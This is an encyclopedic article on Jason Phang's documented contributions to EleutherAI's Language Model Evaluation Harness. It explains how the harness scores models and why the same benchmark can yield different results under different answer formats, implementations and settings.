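# Jason Phang's work on EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness

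## What the evaluation harness is and how it scores a model

Jason Phang is a natural language processing researcher. He was active in EleutherAI, an open research group that works almost entirely online, from its first year, when he was a doctoral student at New York University. The NYU Center for Data Science now lists him among its alumni in its profile *Jason Phang*. *A framework for few-shot language model evaluation*, by Gao, Tow and colleagues (2021), lists him as one of its 17 authors and is the first citable release of EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness.

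The harness, also known as lm-eval, is open-source software for testing language models, the text-predicting programs that underlie chatbots. A user names a model and one or more benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or texts with a scoring rule. The harness runs the benchmarks on the model and reports the scores. According to its current documentation, EleutherAI's *LM Evaluation Harness*, it includes more than 60 benchmarks with hundreds of subtasks.

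### Origins

EleutherAI began in July 2020 on the chat platform Discord. Its first goal was to build a publicly available replication of GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI had announced that year with restricted access. According to *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), most of the early members came from outside academic machine learning and were software engineers, hobbyists or researchers from other fields. The group assembled the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of training text, and released a series of increasingly large models.

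A group that replicates a model needs a way to compare its version with the original. In a history of its first year, EleutherAI (2021) reports that when it released its model GPT-J, the developer Ben Wang announced that it performed about as well as a GPT-3 model of similar size. To make that comparison fairly, both models must be given the same questions, worded and scored in the same way. OpenAI's researchers had described most of their tests in some detail but had not released the code that ran them, so anyone who wanted a fair comparison had to rebuild the tests. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), which covers what the harness's developers learned, describes a broader motive. The developers had often struggled to reproduce results that other papers reported.

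GPT-3 had also changed how models were tested. Many older benchmarks assumed that researchers would first train a model on examples of the task. OpenAI's team instead used few-shot evaluation, in which the tester puts a few solved examples in the prompt and does no further training. (In zero-shot evaluation, the prompt has no examples.) This made the wording of the prompt part of the test, and the people who designed the older benchmarks had never specified that wording.

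Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the harness's repository to 28 August 2020, less than two months after EleutherAI formed. EleutherAI published the first citable release, version 0.0.1, on 2 September 2021. A footnote in the 2024 paper also dates the building of the harness to 2021. Both the 2020 and 2021 dates may be right, since a repository can exist for months before it holds a usable program. EleutherAI (2023) released a rewritten version, 0.4.0, on 4 December 2023 under the title "Major refactor". The design is still changing, and EleutherAI's *Migration Guide* for version 0.5 covers new ways of loading tasks and computing scores.

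### The Key Problem

Suppose a tester asks two models what causes the tides. One writes "gravity" and the other writes "the pull of the Moon". A teacher would probably accept both, but a program that requires an exact match with a stored answer will accept one at most.

People can express one idea in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognizing that two wordings mean the same thing are language models, which are what the tester is trying to measure. Biderman and colleagues call this the Key Problem.

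Human graders can avoid the problem, but they are slow and expensive, and they make mistakes on hard factual questions. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the word sequences that a reply shares with a reference answer. They cost little to run and give repeatable results, but they penalize good paraphrases. More recently, testers have used one language model to grade another, which brings back the circularity, and several research groups have documented flaws in such graders.

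The remaining option is to restrict the possible answers so that nobody has to judge their meaning. This is easy in a few fields, such as programming, where a tester can run a model's code to see whether it works. For most other subjects, testers turned to multiple choice, because a program can mark answers chosen from a fixed list with one correct option. Biderman and colleagues describe this as the most common approach in the literature and the one they know best. However, a multiple-choice score shows whether a model ranks the right answer above the wrong ones, not whether it would have written the right answer without seeing the options. They cite work by Lyu and colleagues from 2024 in which the two kinds of test gave conflicting results.

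### Tasks, models and requests

The harness keeps benchmarks separate from the code that runs particular models. It implements a benchmark as a task, which comprises the data, a template that turns each item into a prompt, the scoring rule and a version number. Contributors can write a task as a short configuration file or, where that is too limiting, in Python. The file that Biderman and colleagues print for the easier half of ARC, a benchmark of school science questions, is 18 lines long. One of those lines defines the whole prompt, which consists of the word "Question:", the question itself, a line break and the word "Answer:".

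The developers try to use the prompt from a benchmark's original paper if it specifies one. For benchmarks that predate prompting, they follow the first paper that turned the questions into prompts, often OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. Few-shot examples come from a reserved set if the task names one, and otherwise from the benchmark's training or validation questions. If none of these exist, the harness uses other questions from the test set.

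The harness uses a simple interface in which it gives a model text and gets back either text or a probability. Every language model has a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and different models cut the same sentence differently. The harness treats the model and tokenizer as one system, so a task deals only in ordinary text. A backend connects the harness to a particular kind of model or to a company's API, the service through which outside programs use its models. Because tasks and backends are separate, someone who adds a task writes it once and can run it on any backend that supports the measurements it needs. Someone who adds a backend can likewise run any existing task whose measurements it supports.

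Three types of request pass across the interface:

- A **log-likelihood** request returns the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a particular answer after a particular prompt.
- A **rolling log-likelihood** request returns the same quantity for a whole document, with no prompt before it. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, comes from this.
- A **generation** request returns text that the model writes until it meets a stopping condition.

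### Scoring a multiple-choice answer

The language models in question work from left to right. Given a run of tokens, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in light of everything before it. Logarithms turn the product into a sum. For a prompt x and an answer y made up of m tokens, y₀ to yₘ₋₁:

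log P(y | x) = Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₀, …, yᵢ₋₁), summed over i from 0 to m − 1

Probabilities are below one, so the logarithms are negative, and a score closer to zero means a more probable answer.

The harness needs only one pass through the model to score an answer. It joins the prompt and the answer and drops the answer's last token, because nothing after that token needs predicting. The model predicts the next token at every position at once, and the last m predictions correspond to the answer's m tokens. The harness adds up the log-probabilities that these predictions assign to the actual answer tokens.

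The harness scores each option by the probability the model assigns to it and takes the highest-scoring option as the model's answer. The model gets one point if that option matches the answer key, and its accuracy is the average over all questions. The model generates no text. Four options take at most four passes through the model. A single-token option needs no pass of its own, because the pass for any other option already gives the probability of every possible first token. Tasks that score only the letters A to D therefore need only one pass. Choosing to score letters instead of full answers can change a model's score considerably.

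A tokenizer may split the prompt and answer differently when they are joined than when they are separate, often because the prompt ends with a space. The harness moves that space to the start of the answer, which prevents most of these mismatches.

### Correcting for length

Each extra token adds another negative log-probability to the sum, so long answers tend to score lower than short ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that a multiple-choice question asks "What causes the tides?" and the key counts "the pull of the Moon" as correct. If "gravity" scores −6.3 and "the pull of the Moon" scores −9.0, the model gives "gravity" about 15 times the probability of the correct answer. It therefore picks "gravity" and gets no point.

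Dividing each score by the answer's length in bytes, the units in which computers store text, changes the result. "Gravity" has 7 bytes and scores −0.90 per byte, while "The pull of the Moon" has 20 bytes and scores −0.45 per byte. The second answer now scores higher, so the same model gets the point.

Dividing by the number of tokens is equally simple, and OpenAI's team did this for most of its GPT-3 tests. In a 2021 post on EleutherAI's blog, Leo Gao, the first-listed author of the harness, explained that the harness left it out because two models can assign identical probabilities to every piece of text and still get different scores if their tokenizers split the text differently. In the example, if "gravity" is one token and the longer answer is five, the longer answer wins by −1.8 to −6.3. If the tokenizer instead splits "gravity" into four tokens, "gravity" wins by −1.58 to −1.8.

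A different kind of correction measures how much the question raises the probability of each answer. The harness computes the log-likelihood of the answer after the real prompt and subtracts its log-likelihood after an empty prompt or a placeholder such as "Answer:". The difference is the pointwise mutual information between prompt and answer. Computing it usually takes an extra pass through the model for each answer. Suppose that "gravity" scores −8.0 without the question and "the pull of the Moon" scores −14.0. The question then raises the log-likelihood of the first by 1.7 and the second by 5.0.

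| Scoring rule (invented figures) | "gravity" | "the pull of the Moon" | Answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw log-likelihood | −6.3 | −9.0 | "gravity" |
| Per token, 1 and 5 tokens | −6.3 | −1.8 | "the pull of the Moon" |
| Per token, 4 and 5 tokens | −1.58 | −1.8 | "gravity" |
| Per byte | −0.90 | −0.45 | "the pull of the Moon" |
| Mutual information | +1.7 | +5.0 | "the pull of the Moon" |

*Surface Form Competition* (2021) gives a reason besides length to use mutual information. A model spreads its probability over every acceptable wording, including wordings that are not among the options. If "PC" gets some of the probability, "computer" gets less, and a worse answer with no close synonyms may score higher. In that study, a version of the correction adapted to each task's subject consistently improved zero-shot results on all the GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. OpenAI had used the simpler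 form on only three benchmarks, and Gao noted that its researchers gave no reason for choosing them except that scores improved.

The harness labels the raw result "acc" and the length-corrected one "acc_norm". Both Gao's post and the 2024 paper say that "acc_norm" divides by bytes. In the current code, as EleutherAI's *Metrics* page shows, it divides by characters, and a separate score, "acc_bytes", divides by bytes. The two scores are the same for plain English text but differ for accented letters and scripts such as Chinese, where one character takes more than one byte.

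None of these rules is neutral. In *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, Oostermeijer (2026) found that dividing by length often over-corrects and favours long answers. He proposes a rule that computes the probability of each option using an explicit assumption about typical answer length. It needs no extra passes and showed less length bias than either standard score across the benchmarks he tried. An accuracy figure from the harness is therefore incomplete without the name of the scoring rule used.

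### Perplexity and generated text

Perplexity requires no questions, only documents. The harness adds up the log-probabilities of all N tokens in a collection and computes:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Because the number of tokens in a text depends on the tokenizer, the harness instead reports perplexity per word and per byte, along with bits per byte, the average number of bits the model would need to encode each byte of the text.

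A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, so the harness cuts long documents into consecutive chunks. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, a document of 4,500 becomes three chunks, and the model has to predict the opening of each with little or no context. This favours models with a higher limit, because they need fewer chunks. Overlapping the chunks would reduce the effect but can take several times as much computation, and Biderman and colleagues judged the simpler method the better compromise.

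Scoring generated text brings back the Key Problem that multiple choice was meant to avoid. The harness has to find the answer in the model's text, usually by searching for a set pattern, and a model that answers correctly in an unexpected form may get no credit. Task authors can chain several filters to clean up the text first, but a low score may still result from the wrong format as easily as from the wrong answer. Outsiders can tell which only if they have the model's output and the extraction code. Log-likelihood scoring avoids this problem. It suits small models and models not trained to follow instructions, which may rank answers sensibly long before they can write a usable one. But it needs the model's probabilities, which many companies' APIs withhold or restrict, so testers of those models often have only generated text to work with.

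## What the record shows Jason Phang contributed

Phang's clearest documented code contribution to the harness concerns models that return text but no probabilities. EleutherAI's release notes for version 0.4.0 list a pull request (a proposed change to a shared code base) by the GitHub user zphang, number 562, titled "Add Anthropic support".

The GitHub account is Phang's. Its profile links to his personal website and describes him as a PhD student at NYU and a researcher at EleutherAI, so it must have been written before NYU listed him as an alumnus. Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets, has a profile in Jason Phang's name with the same username and website.

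### The Anthropic backend

Phang's pull request added support for Anthropic's Claude models to the harness. Anthropic does not offer these models for download, so outside testers have to use its API. Biderman and colleagues give Anthropic's text-completion API as an example of one that provides no log-probabilities, citing its documentation. Without log-probabilities, the backend could support only one of the harness's three request types.

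| Request type | What the harness needs back | Typical use | Possible with a text-only API? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | The probability of a given answer | Ranking multiple-choice options | No |
| Rolling log-likelihood | The probability of a whole document | Perplexity | No |
| Generation | Text | Answers the model writes itself | Yes |

Generated text shows which answer the model gave, but not how probable the other answers were. A tester could estimate those probabilities by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, but that would be expensive and would reveal almost nothing about answers the model rarely gives. The restriction came from Anthropic's API, so better code in the harness could not have removed it.

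Other developers soon changed the backend. Baber Abbasi updated it for a new version of Anthropic's API in pull request 710, and Lintang Sutawika fixed how the harness imported Anthropic's software in pull request 724. Both titles carry the label "Refactor", which marks work on the rewritten harness. EleutherAI's installation instructions for the rewritten version include an optional package for Anthropic's models. Phang added the original support, and at least two other people contributed to the version released in 0.4.0.

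### Comparing open models with text-only ones

Closed models did not always pose this problem. In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) used the harness to compare EleutherAI's open model of that name with four GPT-3 models on OpenAI's API. On the Challenge set of ARC, the school science benchmark, GPT-NeoX-20B scored 38.0% and the largest GPT-3 model scored 43.5%, both without examples in the prompt. The harness ranked ARC's answers by log-likelihood, so the comparison was possible only because OpenAI's API returned probabilities at the time. The team tested the open models with and without examples, but could afford to test GPT-3 only without them.

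The same ARC test cannot run on a model that returns only text. A tester has to rewrite it as a generation task, for instance by showing the options, asking for a letter and searching the reply for it. Suppose an open model gets 60 out of 100 questions right by log-likelihood, and the search finds the correct letter in 60 of a closed model's replies. The closed model may have answered more than 60 correctly but lost points because it phrased some replies in an unexpected way. The open model could not lose points like that, so the equal scores do not show that the two models have equal knowledge.

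Testing both models by generation removes this difference but disadvantages small models and models without instruction training. The tester therefore has to choose between using the same method for both models, and learning little about weaker ones, or using separate methods whose scores are hard to compare.

Generation also adds settings that can change a score, such as how randomly the model picks each word. The alternative is to accept the developer's own figures for any test that needs probabilities. Biderman and colleagues object that this leaves companies evaluating their own models. They add that the cost of running large sets of benchmarks through an API falls most heavily on independent researchers, whose results would be the most credible.

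### Authorship credits

The harness's first citable release lists 17 authors, with Leo Gao and Jonathan Tow first and the other 15 in alphabetical order. Phang is eleventh because of his surname, so his position doesn't indicate how much he did. His inclusion does show that the project counted him as a contributor by September 2021, before the Anthropic pull request.

It is unclear how much work someone had to do to be listed in the citation. The notes for version 0.4.0 include a pull request by Biderman titled "Added notable contributors to the citation block", which suggests that the citation is meant to recognize substantial contributors rather than everyone who changed the code. But the title doesn't specify a threshold, and the change came about two years after the first list.

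Phang is also a co-author of *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, which first appeared in May 2024 and was revised on 31 May 2026. The paper has 30 authors. It lists Biderman, Hailey Schoelkopf and Sutawika as lead authors, and Abbasi, Jessica Zosa Forde, Gao and Tow as second authors. Phang is among the remaining 23, who are again listed alphabetically.

Phang is one of eleven of the harness's original 17 authors who also signed this paper, so he stayed associated with the project for several years. The paper does not specify which authors were responsible for its experiments, writing or recommendations. As a co-author, Phang shares responsibility for its conclusions, but there is no basis for attributing any particular one to him.

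### Other work on the code

The version 0.4.0 notes cover more than 250 pull requests, and only the Anthropic one is under Phang's username. The notes also list that release's first-time contributors, and he is not among them, which suggests but does not prove that he had contributed code earlier. The 2021 authorship credit is stronger evidence of early involvement, but neither it nor the notes identify any specific work he did on the harness in 2020 and 2021.

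Phang made no commits (saved changes to the code) in the year to 1 May 2025, according to *lm-eval*, Ecosyste.ms' index page for the harness. In that year, 158 people made 390 commits. Abbasi made 92 and Schoelkopf 39, together about a third of the total. The page counts 2,953 commits by 292 people over the project's history up to that date.

Commit counts are only a rough measure of a person's contribution. One commit may correct a spelling mistake or add a whole benchmark, and advice on how to design a test leaves no commit. EleutherAI's members did much of their work by discussion on Discord, so Phang may have helped in ways the code history doesn't show, but that possibility doesn't justify crediting him with more than the evidence supports.

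### Credits on GPT-NeoX-20B and the Pile

Credits for two other EleutherAI projects are more detailed. For GPT-NeoX-20B, Sid Black and colleagues list seven people under evaluations: Biderman, Gao, Tow, Black, Shivanshu Purohit, Horace He and Laurence Golding. Phang is not on that list. They credit Phang, Biderman and Gao with experiments on the tokenizer, and Black alone with implementing it.

The team trained this tokenizer on the Pile. Unlike GPT-2's tokenizer, it treats a word at the start of a text the same way as a word after a space. It also has single tokens for runs of up to 24 spaces, so code indented with spaces takes fewer tokens. The handling of spaces also matters for scoring, but the credits do not connect Phang's experiments to the harness.

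These credits are also weak evidence of who built the harness, because they cover the tests of only one model, and a person can help write an evaluation tool without running it on every model their colleagues train. They do mean that other people evaluated GPT-NeoX-20B.

Phang's work on the Pile was closer to evaluation. He implemented and ran an analysis of how well GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict the Pile's text, and he advised the project. The analysis covered four models from each family and used a tenth of the Pile's test data. It measured prediction in bits per byte, where lower is better. The smallest GPT-2 model scored 1.2253 on the Pile overall, and the largest GPT-3 model scored 0.7177.

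Results differed widely between parts of the collection. The largest GPT-3 model scored 0.5280 on background sections from patents but 2.0228 on generated mathematics problems. The researchers compared such scores, allowing for some texts being harder than others, to estimate where training on the Pile would help a model like GPT-3 most. Gao interpreted the results and carried out the project's other evaluations.

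This analysis is linked to the harness's design. According to Biderman and colleagues, the harness follows the Pile's researchers in splitting long documents into non-overlapping chunks, and its use of bits per byte is in line with their work. EleutherAI dates the release of the Pile's preprint to January 1, 2021, so Phang did his part when the harness's repository was only a few months old. He therefore had early, documented experience with a kind of measurement that the harness performs. It is unknown whether he chose the method or wrote any of the harness's code for it.

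### Views on doing research in public

Phang's fullest statement about how EleutherAI worked is the 2022 paper on "science in the open", which he wrote as first author with Herbie Bradley, Gao, Louis Castricato and Biderman. They distinguish between publishing finished models and code, which many groups do, and letting anyone watch and join research in progress. Anyone could enter EleutherAI's Discord server, most channels were public, and members started their own projects and recruited volunteers.

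The paper compares this arrangement with open-source software, where many people inspect the same code and some notice mistakes. It argues that public discussion brings the same scrutiny to research. Outsiders working on similar problems can offer advice, and researchers in an informal setting are more willing to share failed experiments, which seldom reach journals. Newcomers can read a project's history and start helping right away. The authors recall people with little background in computer science becoming core contributors or project leaders within weeks, though they call this evidence anecdotal.

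Julen Etxaniz's first contribution to the harness, pull request 472, fixed bugs that two earlier pull requests had introduced. He later added several multilingual benchmarks and became a co-author of the 2024 paper.

Phang and colleagues also describe three costs:

- **Unreliable effort.** Volunteers may lose interest, deliver late or never finish what they took on.
- **Scooping.** Other groups, some with far more money, can take an idea from a public channel and publish it without credit. EleutherAI's members tried to establish priority by citing their own tweets and writing blog posts, which did not always suffice. The authors accept this loss as worth the benefits.
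- **Dual use.** Some research can help people do harm. The group could review a major release carefully, but it could not review every conversation and had to rely on its members' judgement.

Of the 158 people who committed code to the harness in the year to May 2025, 111 did so only once, according to Ecosyste.ms. A project like this depends on a few regular maintainers. But those who committed once did not necessarily give up, since a researcher who adds one benchmark may have nothing left to do.

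The authors base their argument for openness on their own experience. They attribute much of EleutherAI's success to working in public, but acknowledge that it also had unusually motivated members and prominent projects that attracted volunteers. Those advantages might have produced good results in a more private group too, and the paper includes no comparison that would separate the two explanations.

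Phang alone wrote a personal reflection in 2021 that appears in EleutherAI's history of its first year. He called the group "an AI hacking lab" and praised how quickly its members turned a new idea into a full experiment. He also valued it as a place for casual conversation when the pandemic had cut researchers off from their colleagues. He did not argue there that public research catches more errors, nor did he mention the harness.

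## Why the same benchmark gave different scores

Two testers can run the same model on the same benchmark and report scores more than 20 percentage points apart without either making a mistake. The benchmark fixes the questions but often leaves the testers to decide how to word the prompt, what counts as an answer and how to average the results. In the 2024 paper that Phang co-authored, Biderman and colleagues changed only the answer format to measure how much that decision matters.

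### The answer format

A tester can put a multiple-choice question to a model in at least three ways:

| Format | Does the prompt list the options? | What the harness scores |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze | No | The probability of each answer's full text |
| Letter | Yes, labelled A to D | The probability of each letter |
| Hybrid | Yes, labelled A to D | The probability of each answer's full text |

OpenAI used the cloze format when it adapted ARC for GPT-3. The letter format comes from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge in 57 subjects.

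Biderman and colleagues ran five open models on ARC Challenge in the cloze and letter formats, and on MMLU in the hybrid and letter formats. They used version 0.4.2 of the harness, put no solved examples in the prompt and ranked answers by raw log-likelihood. To switch formats, they changed two lines in the tasks' configuration files. The models date from 2022 and 2023, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

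| Model | ARC, cloze | ARC, letter | MMLU, hybrid | MMLU, letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0% | 26.6% | 27.6% | 24.5% |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2% | 25.9% | 29.1% | 25.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5% | 42.8% | 39.8% | 41.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 72.4% | 48.3% | 58.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7% | 81.3% | 59.7% | 67.1% |

In the letter format, GPT-NeoX-20B and Falcon-7B did no better than random guessing among four options (25%), within the margin of error. Switching from the cloze format to the letter format raised the ARC scores of Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B by more than 20 points but hardly changed Llama-2-7B's score. So no fixed correction can convert a cloze score into a letter score.

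Biderman and colleagues conclude that the choice of prompt affects models' rankings as well as their scores. Their table only weakly supports the claim about rankings. The only change in order is on ARC, where GPT-NeoX-20B and Falcon-7B swap the last two places, and the gap between them is within the error bars with either prompt. The sizes of the gaps between models change much more. Mistral-7B leads Llama-2-7B on ARC by 6.6 points in the cloze format and by 29.6 in the letter format.

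Comparing scores from different formats can also reverse the ranking of two models. Mixtral-8x7B beats Mistral-7B on ARC in both formats, but comparing Mixtral's cloze score of 56.7% with Mistral's letter score of 72.4% would make the smaller model look much better.

Readers of technical reports could not easily avoid this mistake. Biderman and colleagues compared their results with the ARC scores that Mistral AI had published for Mixtral-8x7B and Llama 2 70B, and found them consistent only when they used the letter format rather than the cloze format. They infer that the developers of the Mistral and Llama models used the letter format for ARC, which they consider a reasonable choice, but they found no mention of it in the developers' reports.

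A low score can mean that a model lacks knowledge or that it cannot handle the format. On ARC Easy, GPT-NeoX-20B ranked the right answer first on 72.4% of the questions in the cloze format, but it scored 26.5% in the letter format. The cloze score shows that the model has much of the relevant knowledge. Biderman and colleagues looked at the text it produced after letter-format prompts and found that it was failing to follow the task and the output format.

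They describe what might have happened if OpenAI's GPT-3 paper had made the letter format standard. EleutherAI could have concluded that the Pile, which it had used to train the model, was worthless, and spent months looking for a fault in the data. The letter score reveals a weakness that matters to anyone who needs a model to choose from a lettered list. But without a second format for comparison, you can't tell from that score how much the model knows.

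EleutherAI had noticed the problem by early 2022. In a retrospective on that period, it reports that scoring the text of MMLU's answers instead of their letters raised results by about as much as moving from a model with 6.7 billion parameters to one with 175 billion. Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B did better with the letter format, so scoring the answer text, which suited the models of 2022, understated the performance of some models released a year later.

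### Three implementations of MMLU

The harness itself caused some of the conflicting scores. According to Biderman and colleagues, its versions before 0.4.0 scored MMLU in the hybrid format, although the benchmark's own code compared letters. In 2023, users noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ran the harness, than in Meta's paper. For *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, Hugging Face staff ran eight models through three implementations of MMLU, with five solved examples in each prompt.

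The original code compares the probabilities of the four letters and takes the most probable one as the model's answer. HELM, Stanford University's evaluation software, has the model write its answer and checks whether it is the correct letter. Suppose a model's most probable next word is "Zygote", but the correct letter is the most probable of the four. The original code gives the model a point and HELM does not. The harness compared the probabilities of full answers, which Hugging Face describes as the letter followed by the answer's text. The hybrid format in Biderman and colleagues' experiment scores the text alone.

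| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness, January 2023 code |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 37.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B-Base | 26.9% | 27.5% | 34.0% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

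These figures are much better evidence that implementation can change a ranking. Falcon-40B came first under the harness and third under both other implementations. The harness also narrowed the gap between the best and worst scores from 38 points to 19, because it scored LLaMA-65B about 15 points lower and each of the three weakest models 7 to 10 points higher.

The original code and HELM gave every model scores within 2.4 points of each other, even though the original code compares probabilities and HELM checks generated text. This suggests that whether an implementation scored letters or full answers mattered more here than whether it ranked options or generated text. But Hugging Face's comparison did not isolate that difference, because the harness's prompt also left out the line that names the subject and added the word "Choices". The harness also had a separate problem with the LLaMA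 tokenizer.

While Hugging Face was writing its post, a contributor with the username ollmer and others changed the harness's MMLU task to match the original code, so the development code had the new format before version 0.4.0 was released. For a time, two people who tested a model on MMLU with the harness could have been using different versions of the test.

### Spaces, averages and other settings

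A space at the end of a prompt can lower a score, because the model then has to predict an unusual sequence of tokens and may give a correct answer too low a probability. EleutherAI's release notes for version 0.4.0 list two fixes by the contributor gakada. Pull request 546 moved such spaces to the start of the answer, which is now a rule in EleutherAI's documentation for people who write backends. Pull request 531 is titled "Fix LLaMA tokenization issue".

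In the Hugging Face discussion thread *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, one user reported that later harness code raised the scores of LLaMA-based models by about five points on average and brought LLaMA-65B to 63.7%, in line with Meta's paper. Another user credited both pull requests 531 and 497. The answer format changed in the same period, so these reports cannot show how much of the gain came from the tokenizer fix.

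Two testers can agree on every individual answer and still report different scores because they average the results differently. Suppose a model gets 80% of a benchmark's 100 history questions right and 60% of its 300 law questions. Averaging over all the questions gives 260 out of 400, or 65%, while averaging the two subject scores gives 70%.

MMLU's subjects also differ in how many questions they have. Its official script averages over questions, and Biderman and colleagues say that averaging over subjects instead changes results by several points. Researchers often do not report which average they used. In 2023 a Hugging Face user, ykoreeda, reported in *MMLU reproducibility issue* that the plain average of the subject scores did not match the leaderboard's figure. A member of the leaderboard team replied that the team processed the harness's results with its own code. Lintang Sutawika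 added a weighted average for MMLU to the rewritten harness in pull request 922.

When a model generates its answer as text, the score also depends on the code that extracts the answer. Biderman and colleagues point out that a search pattern may favour models whose replies happen to resemble the format the task's author expected. In notes for an early 0.4 release, EleutherAI said it hoped to make many generative tasks less dependent on how a model formats its output.

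Two scores for the same chat model may also differ because only one tester used a chat template, the code that adds special markers to a prompt to show where each speaker's turn begins. Developers train chat models on conversations with these markers, so without the template, a model has to answer in a format unlike the one it learned. In the same notes, EleutherAI still listed chat templates for locally run models as something it hoped to add. The current documentation covers them.

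Numerical precision can have a similar but smaller effect. The 0.4.0 notes list options for loading a model's weights with fewer bits per number, which saves memory but slightly changes the probabilities. If two answers are almost tied, this can change which one the harness selects.

### A fault in the model files

One of EleutherAI's own errors was unrelated to the benchmark or the harness's settings. GPT-NeoX-20B was too large to fit on one of the graphics processors the team used for training, so Black and colleagues divided its layers into four groups and split the calculations within each group between two processors. One copy of the model thus occupied eight processors. To run the model on a single processor, a user first has to merge the pieces of its weights.

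The merging code had a bug that made the model perform worse. The model still ran and gave answers, so the bug wasn't obvious. According to EleutherAI's retrospective, the launch announcement originally claimed that GPT-NeoX-20B did worse than FairSeq-13B, a smaller model from Meta, on standard language tests such as LAMBADA and HellaSwag. The group later traced this result to the bug and used the unmerged model for every figure in its paper. It was still getting questions from people who believed the model had been a disappointment.

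EleutherAI's announcement (2022) now shows GPT-NeoX-20B ahead on LAMBADA (72.00% to 70.95%) but behind on HellaSwag (53.50% to 57.69%). It has no correction note, so readers cannot tell which figures, if any, the group revised.

The harness could not have prevented this error, because it scores whatever model files it receives, even damaged ones. But it could have helped expose the bug, since the merged and unmerged versions should get nearly identical scores on the same task.

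### Remedies and their limits

The harness's developers have added a way to deal with most of these problems, and each one covers only part of the ground.

Each task in the harness has a **version number**, which starts at 0 and rises by one whenever a change would make new scores incompatible with old ones. The harness prints this number beside the score, and EleutherAI asks users to report it. Automated tests check that a task's behaviour has not changed by accident. But a fix outside the task, such as a change to how the harness handles a tokenizer, can alter scores while the task's version number stays the same, so a full report also needs the harness version.

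Publishing a task's configuration file discloses its format and answers most of the questions that Biderman and colleagues had to guess at for Mistral and Llama. EleutherAI's newest documentation describes how to switch a task between formats by adding a suffix to its name in the command, which makes it easier to check whether a weak score comes from the format. The full command is also worth publishing, since the task's name alone no longer identifies the format.

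Saved outputs help when scores differ because of answer extraction or averaging. The 0.4.0 notes list two pull requests for saving them, #492 by Julen Etxaniz and #563 by the user farzanehnakhaee70. Another researcher can apply a better search pattern to the saved replies, or average the results differently, without paying to run the model again. The outputs remain useful after a company withdraws a model from its API. Researchers cannot use them to convert a cloze score into a letter score, because the two formats use different prompts.

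When none of this information exists, the only option left is to run the test again. Researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models did this for *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024). They retested major models with the same five examples for each subject, published every prompt and prediction, and compared the results with the scores that the models' developers had reported. They could not use identical prompts throughout and made an exception for Anthropic's Claude.

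**Standard errors** deal with chance. A benchmark contains only some of the questions that its authors could have asked, and a different selection would have given a slightly different score. The harness estimates this variation by bootstrapping: it draws many random sets from the benchmark's own questions, allowing repeats, and measures how much the score varies between them. For simple accuracy, a standard formula gives almost the same answer. Mistral-7B scored 50.1% on the 1,172 test questions of ARC Challenge in the cloze format:

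standard error = √(0.501 × 0.499 / 1,172) ≈ 0.0146

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, or about 2.9 points, which agrees with the 2.86 that Biderman and colleagues report. Scores on small benchmarks are much less precise. HumanEval, a programming test, has 164 problems, so a score of 50% has a margin of error of nearly 8 points, and developers often advertise improvements smaller than that.

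The margin applies only to a fixed prompt. Mistral-7B's interval in the cloze format runs from about 47% to 53%, yet its score in the letter format was 72.4%. Adding more questions would narrow the interval but not the gap between the two formats. The margin also excludes the variation between repeated runs of a model that picks its words partly at random. A tester can measure that variation only by running the test several times.

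To measure how much wording affects a score, a tester has to run the same task with many differently worded prompts. Developers in BigScience, an international research collaboration, built tools for this, and most of the project's papers that used them reported a spread of scores instead of a single figure. The harness now includes those tools, but users still have to choose the prompts and do the extra runs.

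## How far the harness standardized comparisons of open models

BigScience's *lm-evaluation-harness + promptsource* (2021) is a fork, or separate copy, of the harness built to run many prompts. It takes them from PromptSource, a shared library of templates, and by default runs every template available for a task. The spread of scores shows whether one model's lead over another depends on how the prompt is worded. If one model scores between 48% and 61% across ten prompts and another between 52% and 55%, a test with a single prompt could put either model first.

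The fork also made some comparisons harder. Its developers warned that it was not backwards compatible with the original harness and only partly supported task versions, so they asked users to report the versions of three pieces of software. The last change to the fork dates from May 2023.

### The Open LLM Leaderboard

The harness reached many more people through the Open LLM Leaderboard, which Hugging Face launched in 2023. Hugging Face ran open models through the harness and published a ranking, so every score came from the same program instead of each developer's own code. By mid-2024 the leaderboard had drawn over two million unique visitors and covered more than 7,500 models, according to Latent Space's *Benchmarks 201*. The final count was over 11,000 models, according to Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page.

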